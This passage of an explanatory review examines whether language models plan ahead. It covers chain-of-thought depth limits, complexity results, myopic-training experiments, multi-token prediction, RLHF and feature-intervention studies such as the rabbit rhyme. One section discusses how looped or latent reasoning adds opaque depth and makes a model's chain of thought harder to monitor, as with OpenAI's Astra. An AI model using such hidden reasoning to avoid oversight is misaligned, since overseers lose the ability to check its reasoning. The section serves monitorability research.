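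In the other experiment, Kambhampati's group trained a transformer on complicated mazes and records of a search algorithm solving them. They then gave it mazes with no walls between the start and the goal. They report that it failed on these, often writing out steps until it reached its length limit. A working search procedure would have solved them almost immediately. But this model was trained on only one kind of problem, and a model trained on varied text might learn more general methods.

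If the sceptical view is right, a network that relies on shortcuts also shouldn't represent an option in its hidden states, work out where it leads and then reject it, just as a route table stores the next turn but not the rejected routes. Finding several candidate words in the hidden states wouldn't refute this view, because any model has to spread probability over several tokens when the next one is uncertain. Refuting it would take an experiment in which changing the predicted outcome of one option makes the network choose another.

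## The case that deliberate planning happens in written steps

Kambhampati's constant-time argument applies to one token at a time. A model that writes 1,000 tokens before its answer runs the network 1,000 times, and each run can use what the earlier ones produced. Some researchers conclude that a single forward pass does too little computation to make a long plan, and that models plan by writing down intermediate results, called a chain of thought, and reading them back. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quotes a short version of this claim, that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks".

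### What a written token adds

Only the sampled token returns to the bottom layer, so writing out an intermediate result lets the network run it through all its layers again. In a model with 60 layers, an immediate answer depends on at most 60 layers in sequence, while an answer that follows 1,000 written tokens can depend on about 60,000.

A longer prompt doesn't have this effect, because the network processes all its positions side by side. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the longest chain of basic operations, such as additions, that a model can carry out between one token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, their upper limit with T tokens of text is

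$$11322+20\log_2 T.$$

Doubling the text adds only 20 operations to more than 11,000. Most of the 11,000 are steps in matrix multiplication, so the figure doesn't mean the model can take 11,000 steps of reasoning per token.

However, a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information, while a hidden state consists of thousands of numbers. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a model must therefore either use tokens to describe its intermediate results or recompute them at each position. Writing should help most when a short note can record the progress so far.

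### Shuffling five objects

Five balls, A to E, lie in a row. A shuffle is a list of five numbers that tells where the ball in each place comes from. For example, 2 3 1 4 5 puts the ball from place 2 in place 1, the ball from place 3 in place 2 and the ball from place 1 in place 3. A model that has to apply a long list of shuffles can write the new row after each one:

| Next shuffle | Row the model writes |
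|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 4 5 | B C A D E |
| 1 2 5 3 4 | B C E A D |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | D B C E A |
| 2 1 4 3 5 | B D E C A |

The model needs only the previous row and the next shuffle to write each row. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), one or two layers are enough for this, however long the list of shuffles is. Each row also takes only 7 bits to record, because there are only 120 possible rows.

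A network that has to answer immediately can't write out the rows. If it applied one shuffle per layer, it could apply only 60 shuffles in 60 layers. It could do better by merging neighbouring shuffles, because two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle. Merging the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at the same time, halves the list. Repeating this reduces 1,000 shuffles to one in ten rounds, and a million in 20. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, so a network with a fixed number of layers will fail at some length unless there is a faster method.

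Most complexity theorists think no method works in a fixed number of rounds, though nobody has proved it. Their reasoning compares two classes of problem:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that logic circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate reports whether at least half of its inputs are true. Each gate may take any number of inputs, but the number of gates may grow no faster than a power of the input length. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in this class.
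- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

Barrington proved in the 1980s that every problem in NC¹ can be translated into a list of shuffles of five objects. A fixed-depth network that could compute the result of such a list at any length would therefore mean that TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, which few experts expect. With four objects or fewer, the shuffles break down into simpler operations that a fixed-depth network can do in parallel.

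The example matters for planning because a planner has to know what state the world will be in after each action, and a system that can't work this out for 50 actions can't check a 50-action plan. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows that following chess moves, evaluating code and tracking the entities in a story all contain the five-object problem.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers to track the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. One group was trained only on the final order. A second was also trained to predict the intermediate orders, but never received them as input. A third wrote out the intermediate orders and read them back, and only this group solved the task well. Accuracy in the other two groups mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected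 from guessing the object in each position. The second group had the same information about the intermediate steps during training as the third, so extra training information doesn't explain the difference.

### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give a general account of how much writing helps. If n is the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model writes before its answer, then

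$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\;\subseteq\;\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\;\subseteq\;\mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n).$$

TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve after writing t(n) tokens. SPACE is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve with a given amount of memory.

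The left half means that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token per step. In the proof, each token records only the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions it moved. Attention then reconstructs the relevant part of the machine's memory from these tokens. The right half limits what a transformer can do with a short chain of thought.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can do |
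|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ (an earlier result) |
| About log n | Only problems that need memory of about log n |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the shuffles |
| About n² | Also find out whether one-way streets lead from one place to another |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

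Li and colleagues explain why a few tokens add so little. Ten tokens with two possible values each make only 1,024 possible chains of thought. A wide enough circuit could check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is correct. With 1,000 tokens, there are far too many chains to check this way.

The left half of Merrill and Sabharwal's result holds for a slightly idealised transformer. Its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, each attention head divides its weight equally among the positions it selects, no position attends to itself, and the normalisation step is more flexible than usual. The right half requires only the assumption about precision.

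Li and colleagues prove a similar result for transformers with fixed precision and a fixed number of layers, whose hidden states grow in length as log n. Such a transformer can reproduce any logic circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, where T is at most a power of n. Each token is the output of one gate, and the transformer reads it back as input, so later gates can use it without needing more layers. The result allows a different transformer for each input length. They also prove that, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a fixed-depth transformer can solve the shuffles problem if it writes about n tokens, but not if it writes none.

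Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this reasoning to planning. They cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about choosing actions when the outcomes are partly random. If some widely held conjectures are true, low-depth circuits can't solve this problem in general, so a network of limited depth should have difficulty doing much planning in one pass.

These limits apply as inputs keep growing. They don't imply that a network with 60 layers will fail on 100 shuffles, which take only seven rounds of merging. One of Li and colleagues' theorems implies that a transformer with fixed precision can't determine whether a long enough list contains an odd number of ones. Yet in their experiments, shallow models did well on a similar counting task without reading back any written steps, partly because the sequences were too short for the limit to matter.

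In practice, much depends on whether a problem has a shortcut like merging. Li and colleagues also study repeated squaring, in which each step squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. For suitably chosen divisors, cryptographers conjecture that no parallel method is much faster than squaring one step at a time. It is unclear how much of everyday planning resembles squaring and how much resembles shuffles.

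### Plans that outlast the context window

Agents that work for hours provide a more practical argument for written planning. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When an agent starts again with a fresh window, it loses the old hidden states, so a plan survives only if it was written down. The model might, however, form a similar plan again from the original request.

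Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes two designs for such agents. In the earlier one, an agent broke a product description into a task list. A coding agent then built one feature at a time and left files from which the next session could continue. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, this design turned a request such as building a copy of Slack into a feature list, a progress file, a code repository, a start-up script and flags recording which features passed their tests. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* says that a short script and one structured file are enough to build a working agent of this kind in an evening.

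Anthropic's later design has a planner, a generator and an evaluator, which built complete applications over several hours. InfoQ (2026) reports that a run goes through five to fifteen rounds of revision and sometimes takes up to four hours. These times are how long the agents ran, whereas METR's task lengths are how long the tasks take humans.

The rounds of revision are a form of search. The generator produces an attempt, the evaluator assesses it, and the next attempt depends on the result. This differs from Bush and colleagues' definition of planning in one respect, because the agent observes the consequences of an attempt after making it and doesn't have to predict them.

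A task list is weaker evidence of search, since the model may only be following a familiar pattern. Writing one may also take some internal planning, because a sensible first item has to suit later items that the model hasn't written yet.

### Whether models learn to use what they write

Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their positive results don't show that transformers can learn to use written steps well. The results about limits are more robust, because training can't teach a network to do something that no setting of its weights can do. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that training that rewards only the final answer can produce step-by-step reasoning, but only with the right data. The success of current agents shows that models learn to use written steps, but it doesn't show that they use them the way the proofs do.

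In the proofs, the answer depends on the written tokens. A real model might instead compute an answer in its hidden states and then write a justification, and only experiments on that particular model can detect this. The argument from depth rules it out only for problems that need more sequential steps than one forward pass can perform, so the argument doesn't apply to easy questions.

Some evidence suggests that the content of the text matters. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues in which a model wrote a row of dots in place of its reasoning. The model did no better than when it answered directly, so the extra tokens alone didn't help. Newer models may behave differently.

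### Looping without words

The case for written planning also depends on the architecture. Coconut, a design from Meta, feeds the final hidden state back into the network as the next input, in place of a token. This multiplies the possible depth between readable tokens by the number of such steps. If a model like Gemma 3 27B took 1,000 steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' limit would rise from about 11,700 operations to about 11.7 million.

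A looped transformer instead passes its hidden states through the same layers several times before it produces a token. The machine-learning writer Raschka gives the example of Ouro, a ByteDance model that runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that lets the user choose the number of loops. Raschka reports that the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short passages, hardly improved after about eight loops, while its scores on school mathematics and programming improved with more. This supports the idea that problems with several steps need depth, but it also shows that some of that depth can come from looping rather than written steps.

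Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer feeds back both the sampled token and the final hidden state. Billion-parameter versions roughly matched standard models trained on 1.5 times as much text. They sometimes wrote shorter reasoning, although Raschka notes that this effect disappeared after the models were trained to follow instructions. For the same number of tokens, the total depth is no greater than in an ordinary transformer, but the intermediate results no longer have to be expressed in words.

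It isn't always clear what counts as writing. Google's DiffusionGemma produces many tokens in parallel and revises them over several passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that, for the same computation, the model's hidden depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can't read what passes between the revisions, but only 1.1 times if they can.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose counting text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, and if later changes haven't turned it into a code for something else. By this rule, an agent's written notes and summaries add no hidden depth, while Coconut's steps and extra loops do. The rule still counts a chain of thought as readable even if ordinary training has garbled it.

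These designs may already be in use in leading models. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes a report by The Information that OpenAI's Astra loops part of its network. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Sheffield and colleagues say that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, but that the cause is unclear. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. At that depth, the model would still have to write out intermediate steps to complete a calculation with 100,000 dependent steps.

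## Whether next-token training rewards preparation for later tokens

In next-token training, the model is scored at each position only on its prediction of the token that comes next. But the prediction at position 40 also depends, through attention, on the hidden states at positions 1 to 39. Training can therefore improve that prediction by changing what the network computes at position 12.

### How a later loss reaches an earlier position

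To adjust the weights, training works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These slopes together form the gradient. A transformer uses the same weights θ at every position, but we can pretend that each position i has its own copy, θᵢ, and add up the results:

$$\nabla_{\theta}L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big(\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j\Big)$$

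Here ℓⱼ is the loss at position j. The first term improves position i's own prediction. The second makes the hidden states at position i more useful to later positions. In a text with 64 predictions, the first position has one term of the first kind and 63 of the second, though those 63 can be weak. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) measured both parts in Pythia-410M, an open model with public training checkpoints, and found that the immediate part was consistently larger.

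Suppose an obituary begins "Anna Berg was born in January 1950 and died in December 2003". Working out at "2003" that Berg lived to 53 doesn't help to predict the full stop, but it will help if the text later gives her age. Wu and colleagues call this kind of preparation pre-caching. Recognising that the text is an obituary helps to predict the next word and also words much further on. They call such information breadcrumbs, because the network computes it for the current prediction and it happens to be useful later.

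To tell the two apart, they trained networks without the second term of the gradient, which they call myopic training. A myopic network still reads earlier hidden states and still learns how to read them. But training never adjusts an earlier position to make it more useful to a later one, so whatever the network finds there is breadcrumbs. Formally, its weights satisfy

$$\tilde\theta\in\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{\theta}\sum_{i}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta),$$

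where the last argument stands for the weights at the current position and the others for the weights that produced the past. In other words, these are the best weights for the present prediction, given the past that they themselves produce. The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic network minus the loss of the best unrestricted one. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches such weights if the loss is convex and meets some further conditions. Real networks don't have convex losses, so in practice the measured gap is an estimate.

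### A task that requires preparation

They first tried an artificial task in which preparation should matter. At each position n, the network receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n.$$

When the switch is off, the network only has to copy the current number. When it is on, the network needs the sines of the previous ten numbers. The sine of the current number is never useful at the current position.

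A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing sin(10xₙ) in its first layer as each number arrives, then adding up ten stored results in its second layer. Without this preparation, the second layer has to compute the whole sum from ten raw numbers at once, which is much harder for a small network.

Ordinary training produced the first solution. With p = 0.3, the ordinary network's loss, divided by p, was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a network that always outputs zero. With p = 1, the myopic network did no better than always outputting zero. Linear probes could recover sin(10xₙ) from the ordinary network after the first layer. The probes couldn't have computed it themselves, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship.

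Preparation helped even when the network seldom needed it. With p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten positions will use a given sine. The ordinary network still had a far lower loss (0.096) than the myopic one (1.10). So next-token training can produce preparation that usually goes unused, at least when the network has spare capacity for it.

### What GPT-2 loses without preparation

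For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained networks with the smallest GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters) from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens each.

| Network | What it can use from earlier positions | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Breadcrumbs and prepared information | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Breadcrumbs only | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | Hidden states from a frozen copy of the ordinary network | 3.26 |
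| No context | Nothing | 5.33 |

Context lowers the loss from 5.33 to 3.28 nats, a reduction of 2.05. The myopic network, which does not prepare for later tokens, achieves 1.93 nats of that reduction. Preparation accounts for the remaining 0.12 nats, about 6%. The myopic network did better at the start of a passage, where there is little past to use, and fell behind as the passage went on.

The 0.12-nat figure may understate how much the ordinary network relies on preparation, because a myopic network can learn other ways to make the same predictions. It is also an average, so a benefit of 2 nats on 6% of tokens and none elsewhere would give the same figure. Because the passages were short, the experiment couldn't detect preparation for tokens more than 63 positions ahead.

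In multiplication, the benefit of preparing for later tokens depended on the length and order of the numbers. Wu and colleagues trained ordinary and myopic networks of the same design to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. Both were almost always right when neither number had more than four digits, so testing only these easy problems would have suggested that preparation hardly matters. When the first number had four digits and the second eight, the ordinary network was right 99% of the time and the myopic one 26%. With the eight-digit number first, the figures were 51% and 41%.

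The gap may also grow with model size. Wu and colleagues gave Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters further training, either ordinary or myopic, and found that the gap widened with size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that preparation is no longer negligible in the largest of these models. However, all the models started from ordinary pretrained checkpoints. The disruption of switching to myopic training could have made the gap too large, or the myopic models could have kept some of the preparation they had already learned, which would make it too small.

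The loss gap between ordinary and myopic training depends on more than model size. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny four-layer networks on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 nats is about six times GPT-2's, though the network is much smaller. One possible reason is that such stories keep repeating names and objects, and a transformer typically continues a repeated pattern by using one attention layer to prepare information for a second. The Pythia results alone are therefore not enough to predict the gap for a current frontier model.

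The myopia gap is also not a measure of planning. The sine task requires preparation but involves no goal. In the accountant sentence, a representation of "accountant" immediately helps to predict "an", so training would favor forming it even in a myopic network. That representation would count as a breadcrumb, but it could also meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning. A model can therefore have a small gap and still do a lot of planning in which the goal already affects the next word. A small gap is better evidence against plans that don't affect the text for a while, such as a rhyme word that a model chooses at the start of a long line.

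### Whether preparation harms the current prediction

A small gap could also result from two large effects that nearly cancel. To use invented numbers, if ignoring the future improved a network's current predictions by 0.50 nats but worsened later ones by 0.62, the gap would be only 0.12 nats, even though the ordinary network devotes a lot of its capacity to preparation.

The locally myopic network in the table tests whether preparing for later tokens makes next-token prediction worse. It gets its past hidden states from the ordinary network, so it can use all its computation to predict the next token. This improves the loss by only 0.02 nats, so GPT-2 apparently loses very little next-token accuracy by preparing.

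Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, approached the same question by changing the architecture. Their network has two positions for each token. At one, it reads the token and stores hidden states for all later positions to use. At the other, it makes its prediction, and it discards the hidden states from this position after 64 tokens. If preparation and prediction compete for the same hidden states, separating them should lower the loss. It did, by 0.042 nats in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 nats in one with 1.7 billion.

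But the second position also gives the network more computation per token. For comparison, Monea and colleagues trained a version with the same extra computation in which one position still does both jobs. The separated version beat it by 0.019 to 0.021 nats at all five sizes. So most of the improvement in the largest model came from extra computation, and the gain from separation didn't grow with size. On text from other sources, the gain from separation was larger, roughly 0.05 to 0.10 nats. The two jobs seem to compete, but only slightly on text like the training data.

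### Features that the next token doesn't need

Researchers often find information in hidden states that doesn't help predict the next token. The network may have prepared it for later tokens, but it may also be a side effect of using the same weights at every position. If a network learns to work out people's ages because they help predict the next token at some positions, it may also do so at positions where they don't help.

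Rofin and colleagues divide the gradient into three parts for any chosen hidden state. The direct part comes from the next prediction and passes through that hidden state. The pre-cached part also passes through it but comes from later predictions. The shared part affects the hidden state only because other positions use the same weights, and doesn't pass through it.

To find out which part of the training update produced a feature, they train a network and fit a probe for the feature. Then they repeat the training with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. At each step of this second run, they measure how far each part of the update moves the feature towards its final form.

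They applied this to a network that learned to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's pieces. Given the moves so far, only some squares affect which moves are legal next. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part. A larger number means that the part contributed more to the network's representation of the square.

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
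|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The network still represents the irrelevant squares, but less accurately. Preparation for later tokens explains some of this, and shared weights seem to explain more, although the figures come from one network and its 16 central squares. Much of what looks like foresight in a hidden state could therefore be a side effect of using the same weights at every position.

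One of their toy tasks required preparation. The network saw ten random tokens and then had to output whichever token had most often followed "A". To solve the task, one layer has to mark the tokens that come after "A" so that the next layer can count them. These marks don't help predict the random tokens themselves. Networks with ordinary training were right at least 99% of the time, and myopic ones about 76%.

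Retraining a large model in this way would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, Rofin and colleagues used interventions instead. They took about 14,600 features from an auxiliary network that breaks up the hidden states of one layer, removed each feature at one position i, and compared the effects on later predictions:

$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

Here dⱼ is the change in the model's prediction of token j, over a window of about ten tokens. A feature with a high Q matters mostly for later tokens. One that responds to the article "An" has a Q of 0.011, so it affects almost only the next token. The highest Q, about 13,700, belongs to a feature for class and method definitions in code. Features with very high or very low Q were more often about code or the formal structure of text than features with intermediate Q.

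They then trained a linear map on the same hidden states to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. If models can anticipate later tokens because they prepare for them, this map should rely on features with a high Q. But it relied more on features that mainly affect the next token. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that lookahead comes from breadcrumbs, not implicit planning.

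The result is a good reason not to infer preparation from a probe's ability to predict later tokens, but I doubt that it rules out planning. A linear map will favour features that point directly to particular words. A feature that records "this is the inside of a class definition" may affect the next ten tokens without pointing to any of them, and later layers may have to combine it with other information before it helps predict a particular word. A planned word that already helps predict the next one, as "accountant" helps predict "an", would also count as direct here.

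### Training on more than the next token

Developers can reward lookahead more directly by changing what the model has to predict. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained models to predict the next n tokens from each position:

$$L_n=-\sum_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_{t+i}\mid w_{\le t})$$

With n = 2, the model has to predict both "an" and "accountant" when it has read only as far as "is". Representing the profession at that point then improves its score on "accountant" as well as on "an".

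Let X be the article and Y the profession. With the invented probabilities from earlier (60% "an accountant", 10% "an auditor", 25% "a bookkeeper" and 5% something else beginning with "a"), the lowest possible average loss on X is 0.61 nats, and on Y, before seeing the article, it is 1.03. Gloeckle and colleagues split the total as follows:

$$H(X)+H(Y)=H(X\mid Y)+2\,I(X;Y)+H(Y\mid X).$$

H is the uncertainty about a token, and I is the information that the two tokens share. Here the profession determines the article, so the first term is zero and the shared information is 0.61 nats. The total is 2 × 0.61 + 0.42, or 1.64 nats. Ordinary training also includes the 0.42 nats, but one position later, and it counts the shared information once instead of twice.

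The same applies to decisions that affect a longer stretch of text. Gloeckle and colleagues calculate that a hard choice that determines what follows gets a weight of n(n+1)/2, while an inconsequential token gets n. For n = 4, the weights are 10 and 4.

Predicting several tokens at once helped larger models write code. A model with 13 billion parameters solved 12% more problems on the programming test HumanEval than a comparable next-token model, and 17% more on another test, MBPP. The smallest models got worse, perhaps because they had no capacity to spare. Predicting more tokens wasn't always better. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of MBPP problems solved at the first attempt rose from 30.0% to 33.8% when it predicted four tokens at once, but only to 30.7% when it predicted eight.

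The benefit was less clear outside programming and after longer training. On multiple-choice language tests, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four made the results slightly worse. On school mathematics, predicting two tokens helped after 200 billion tokens of training but hurt performance after 500 billion.

One of their smaller experiments suggests why the benefit might fade. Training on children's stories to predict two tokens at a time helped very small models learn to complete names that had appeared earlier in the story. The advantage disappeared at 100 million parameters, where ordinary training taught the same skill. The extra targets may sometimes only help models learn features sooner than they would with ordinary training.

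The loss can reward something that is still hard for a network to learn. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) proves that in a simplified two-layer transformer, once attention has settled almost entirely on single positions, the error can stay large while the gradient that would correct it becomes exponentially small. Teacher forcing causes a different learning problem on some path-finding puzzles, where it lets a network predict most of the path without looking ahead.

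Other methods train a model to predict its own future hidden states. One, NextLat, predicts the next hidden state from the current one and the next token, and repeats this for several steps, so errors accumulate. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (Shi, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adds a summary of the last few hidden states and trains the model to predict what that summary will be several tokens later. The researchers discard the extra parts after training, so the finished model works like any other.

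In a comparison of four models with a billion parameters each, trained on 100 billion tokens, next-token training scored 8.8% on HumanEval, multi-token prediction 9.2%, NextLat 10.6% and the new method 11.3%. The new method also predicted more accurately than NextLat at longer distances, up to eight tokens ahead. These are small differences between small models, and eight tokens is about half a sentence, so the results provide little evidence about whether models plan a whole essay.

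Better scores also don't show that the model uses its predictions of later tokens to choose the next one. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) proposes a design that makes it easier for the model to do so. The model forms several hidden predictions of upcoming tokens that can all influence one another, so its prediction of the fifth token can change its prediction of the first.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compressed groups of hidden states into short codes and measured how much information the codes before an output shared with the codes for later tokens. Multi-token training increased lookahead only modestly. The task mattered more, and lookahead was longer on tasks that required it. This fits the results on artificial tasks, where next-token training alone produced preparation for later tokens when the task depended on it.

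### Reinforcement learning and the model's own tokens

In pretraining, an earlier position can help a later one only through its hidden states, because the text is already fixed. In reinforcement learning, it can also help by choosing a different token. With the usual method of scoring whole responses, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta}J=\mathbb{E}\Big[A\sum_{t}\nabla_{\theta}\log p(w_t\mid w_{<t})\Big],$$

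where A is the response's score relative to other attempts at the same problem. Even if a developer blocked all gradients from later positions to earlier hidden states, the first token of a successful proof would still become more likely.

This rewards a model more strongly for beginning well, but doesn't require it to represent the ending. A model could learn that "we proceed by induction" is a good opening for certain problems without working out the rest of the proof. In Millidge's terms, it would have amortised the choice.

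In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of planning in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people are likely to prefer. These models predicted human text worse than the base models they came from, even on chat data and even after further training on the text being predicted. But they were much better at predicting their own text. When continuing their own writing, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models.

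RLHF models' responses to the same prompt also had a common structure. Li, Shi and colleagues collected 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. On average, about a quarter of an RLHF model's responses to a prompt shared a passage roughly a sentence long. Several such passages often appeared word for word in the same order, with different text between them. The researchers call these passages anchor spans and suggest that they work as an implicit blueprint. Base models showed no such structure, even with settings that made their text about as varied overall as the RLHF models' text.

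Their explanation is that planning is easier when the future is less random. In the earlier mystery story, a pretrained model that is equally likely to accuse the butler or the nurse would waste its preparation for the butler's confession half the time, compared with 1% of the time for a model that accuses the butler 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore make preparation more worthwhile by making the model's behaviour more predictable.

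The evidence that RLHF models prepare more is weaker. Linear probes on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model could predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one more accurately after RLHF. However, the base model's hidden states were better for predicting the RLHF model's later tokens than the RLHF model's hidden states were for predicting the base model's. This suggests that the probes improved because the text had become easier to predict, not because the hidden states contained more information about later tokens. The researchers also didn't intervene on the hidden states to test whether an upcoming anchor span affects the words before it, so the anchor spans could be stock passages that the model has learned to produce in order.

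A model's responses can also become more alike without any benefit to planning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method, on path-finding tasks. The model's paths keep getting less varied even after it has reached 100% accuracy on its training data.

More recently, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for predicting how a computer environment would respond to actions. The model's prediction accuracy on records from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, and the training also improved its performance as an agent. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages to an unknown recipient. Before the training, the model wrongly predicted the effect of changing a routing setting. Afterwards, it correctly predicted that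 this change alone would fail, because the server checks the recipient first, and it changed the list of recipients instead.

The model rejected an action because of its predicted result, which counts as search by Bush and colleagues' standard. But it did so in its written reasoning, where each prediction could draw on many forward passes. Higher accuracy at predicting the environment could come from improvements in the written reasoning, the hidden computation or both, and the scores don't distinguish between these possibilities.

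## Whether a planned word shapes the words before it

The most direct tests of internal planning use short texts, such as rhyming couplets, in which researchers know roughly which word the model will produce and where. Since 2025, several groups have changed a model's representation of that word before the model produces it, to see whether the words leading up to it change too. They disagree about how common such planning is and about where the network stores the planned rhyme.

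### The carrot and the rabbit

Researchers at Anthropic ran the first of these experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, picking "rabbit" only at the end of the line because it rhymes with "grab it" and fits the mention of a carrot.

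To check, the researchers traced a feature circuit, a diagram of the features that activate one another on the way to an output. Working backwards from "rabbit", they found an important part of the circuit at the line break before the second line. There, the sound at the end of the first line had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model wrote "His".

With the "rabbit" features suppressed at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This line has no animal, and it also lacks the word "like", which had set up the comparison with one. The "rabbit" features therefore influenced an earlier word as well as the last one, which meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning.

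The researchers also injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into the model as it completed a random sample of 25 poems. The poems gave no reason to choose these words, but the new line ended on the injected word 70% of the time. After a line about the moon's gentle light, the model had originally ended the next line with "the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This doesn't rhyme, but the meadow makes "green" a natural ending.

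In another test, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token at a time. The last word of the line changed only when they did this at the line break before it. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) injected random features into three small open models, and most of the features had their largest effect at the last token before the model chose its next word. If the "green" feature had only pushed the output towards "green", it should also have worked best at the last token before the rhyme, rather than at the line break.

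The position test used only one poem, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model didn't plan or their tools didn't detect the plan. Maar and colleagues point out that the researchers didn't analyse the last word of the first line, so the model may have represented the rhyme there too. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, because the company hasn't released the model's weights.

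### "A" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in Qwen-3, a family of open models. In their sentences about accountants and biologists, the planned word is only two tokens away, so even a modest model might plan that far ahead. Of their 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 require "a" and 105 require "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. Recall of "an", the share of those 105 cases in which the model correctly writes "an", is therefore more informative than overall accuracy.

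The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". Recall of "an" then rose steadily with model size, passing 0.8 only at 14 billion parameters.

Smaller models can often produce the right word but don't use it to choose the words before it. After the correct article, models with more than 4 billion parameters named the intended profession or object over 80% of the time. In a similar task, models read how many animals there were and how many had left, then continued from "Now there". Small models produced sentences like "there are 1 dog", where the number was right but hadn't affected the verb.

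In the 14-billion-parameter model's circuits, features for "accountant" are already active at "is". They activate features that promote "an", which lead the model to write it. Removing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly written "a", even one with 4 or 8 billion parameters, strengthening such features made "an" much more likely, while strengthening randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither removing nor strengthening such features had much effect on sentences that need "a", which the models write by default.

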